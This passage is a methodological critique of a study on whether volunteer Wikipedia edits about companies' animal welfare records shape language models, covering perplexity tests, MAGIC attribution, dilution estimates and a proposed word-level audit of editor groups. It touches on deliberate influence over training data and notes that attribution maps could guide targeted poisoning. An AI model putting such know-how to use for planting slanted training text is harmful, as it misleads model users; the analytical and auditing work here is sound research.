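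The perplexity results don't separate slant from subject matter either. The abstract describes the test passages as "held-out", meaning that the model had not trained on them, but according to the methods section, the researchers tested each model on the same two sets of text they had used for training. The lower perplexity could come partly from memorising the passages. Fine-tuning on the edits reduced perplexity on the edits by 29 percent, and fine-tuning on random Wikipedia passages reduced perplexity on those passages by 26 percent. This is what one would expect if training on any text makes a model better at predicting that text. The study's figure of 32 percent compares the two fine-tuned models with each other.

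Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They suggest that future studies use animal welfare text by other writers, to separate the effect of the volunteers' framing from that of the subject. To test framing, researchers could fine-tune one model on the edited articles and another on the versions from before the edits, using equal amounts of text. They could then ask both models to introduce the companies, using prompts that don't mention animals.

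The validation of the MAGIC scores is sound, but the reported p-value overstates its strength. In each of the ten runs (five orders for each set of queries), the researchers left out five subsets of the documents and compared the predicted effects with the real ones. The two rankings agreed perfectly every time, and the paper gives a p-value below 10⁻²³. Five subsets can be ranked in only 120 ways, so the exact two-sided p-value for a perfect match is 2/120, or about 0.017. The reported value probably comes from an approximation that fails when the correlation is perfect. Ten perfect matches are still good evidence that MAGIC correctly predicted the effects of removing documents from this fine-tuning set.

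### From 236 documents to trillions of tokens

The edits made up half of the documents in the MAGIC experiment, and they were among the last text that the model trained on. Neither would be true in pretraining. Brazilek and colleagues recognise that a much larger corpus would dilute the edits, but estimate that the effect would shrink only by a factor of two to five. Their central calculation is

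dilution = 15 trillion ÷ (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

The 15 trillion is the number of tokens in a leading model's pretraining corpus, and the 1 trillion is their figure for the small Llama model. One 3 is the extra weight that developers give Wikipedia, and the other is the number of times the model trains on it.

This calculation compares two pretraining corpora, but the researchers measured the effect in fine-tuning. The edits made up half of the fine-tuning documents, whereas a similar campaign would make up roughly one token in 93 million in pretraining, on a generous estimate, so the edits' share would fall by a factor of about 46 million. Their effect might shrink far less, since the number of planted texts can matter more than their proportion, but nothing in the study supports a factor of two to five.

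The two 3s also seem to count the same thing twice, because developers usually give a source extra weight by training on it more often. The formula gives a dilution of 5 with three passes in total, or 15 with a single pass, as in the published version of Dolma.

Brazilek and colleagues' better argument rests on the edits' corroborating sources. The broken promises and criticisms that the volunteers added also appear in newspapers, trade publications and campaigners' reports, which developers collect from the web. The model therefore trains on a cluster of similar texts, and the researchers think the Wikipedia section serves as its "authoritative anchor". They add that larger models memorise more of their training examples, and that the edits appear in articles with much other information about the same companies, which could strengthen the association.

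This makes it more plausible that a large model associates a supermarket with caged hens, but less likely that the edits are the reason. If a hundred other pages report the same broken promise, a model trained without the Wikipedia section would probably still learn about it. Wikipedia could still add emphasis, for example by giving the promise its own section, or lead other writers to mention it. Measuring that contribution would require removing the edits while leaving the rest of the cluster in place.

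The paper doesn't say when the volunteers made the edits, so it is unknown whether the Llama models had already trained on them. Meta gives December 2023 as the data cutoff for both models, so later edits could not have been in the pretraining text. The researchers supplied the text themselves, so the experiments would have worked either way and provide no direct evidence for the claim that the edits' influence is "already baked into the models people use today".

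The researchers also did not score any chatbot's answers. They measured prediction quality and call connecting it to conversation important future work. Bergson, the software library they used, already has a suitable method. A researcher can have the model write several answers to a prompt, use another language model to rate how prominently each one treats animal welfare, and trace those ratings back to the training data. Quirke and colleagues report that researchers used this approach to find the training data behind a model's harmful answers, and that filtering out the data reduced the behaviour.

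### Auditing a group of editors

Attribution could be used to audit Wikipedia editors if someone combined it with a record of who wrote each word, such as TokTrack. An auditor would choose a model and a question, identify the Wikipedia snapshot in the model's training corpus, and label every word with the account that introduced it. The auditor would then calculate an attribution score for each word and could add up the scores for any group of accounts.

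Word-level scores already exist. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to score individual tokens in the fine-tuning data of a model with 7 billion weights, to find which ones helped it answer questions about biosecurity. When they filtered out the 10 percent of tokens with the highest scores and retrained the model, its loss on those questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they filtered out a random 10 percent.

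Scoring whole documents can be too crude. In an experiment described by Matlin and colleagues, removing the highest-scoring 10 percent of documents reduced toxic language in a model with 160 million weights by at most 10 percent. The document scores mixed toxic passages with common words and harmless outliers. Suppressing particular tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity to between a tenth and a quarter of its original level, in models with up to 1 billion weights. A Wikipedia article also mixes many people's work, so its total score could hide two editors whose contributions cancel out.

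Adding up the words that a group wrote would still miss the facts that it deleted. Matlin and colleagues point out that removing data and replacing it are different counterfactuals, and an audit needs the second, since Wikipedia's readers would not have found a blank space if the group had never edited. MAGIC's formula could be adapted for this. The auditor would put the earlier wording into the training run with a multiplier of 0, so that it has no effect but still gets a score. The estimate is then

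change without the group's edits ≈ scores of the earlier wording − scores of the group's wording

If the group had deleted the sentence mentioning Pellworth's water treatment plant, that sentence would count as part of the earlier wording. But choosing the earlier wording requires judgement, because other editors might have changed the article in the meantime.

An auditor would also need to compare the group with other editors who wrote a similar amount on the same subject. Aviation enthusiasts, for example, will have a large influence on a model's answers about aircraft even if their articles are balanced. Since similar edits interact, the auditor should check the summed scores by training at least a small model on both versions of the text.

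Nobody seems to have carried out such an audit. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* is a proposal without new experiments, and *GUDA* deals with image generators. Heo and colleagues used their group estimates to choose fine-tuning data for a language model with 8 billion weights, but checked those estimates against retraining only for small classifiers. The best candidates for an audit are open models with public training data and intermediate states, because an outsider can establish which version of each article they trained on. Only the developer could audit a commercial model, and would have to choose between TrackStar, which is practical to run but often inaccurate, and MAGIC, which would take several times as much compute as the original pretraining.

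Campaigners could also use the results. Matlin and colleagues warn that maps of which sources influence a model could guide targeted poisoning. If an audit identified a group's most influential paragraphs, the group would learn what to write next.
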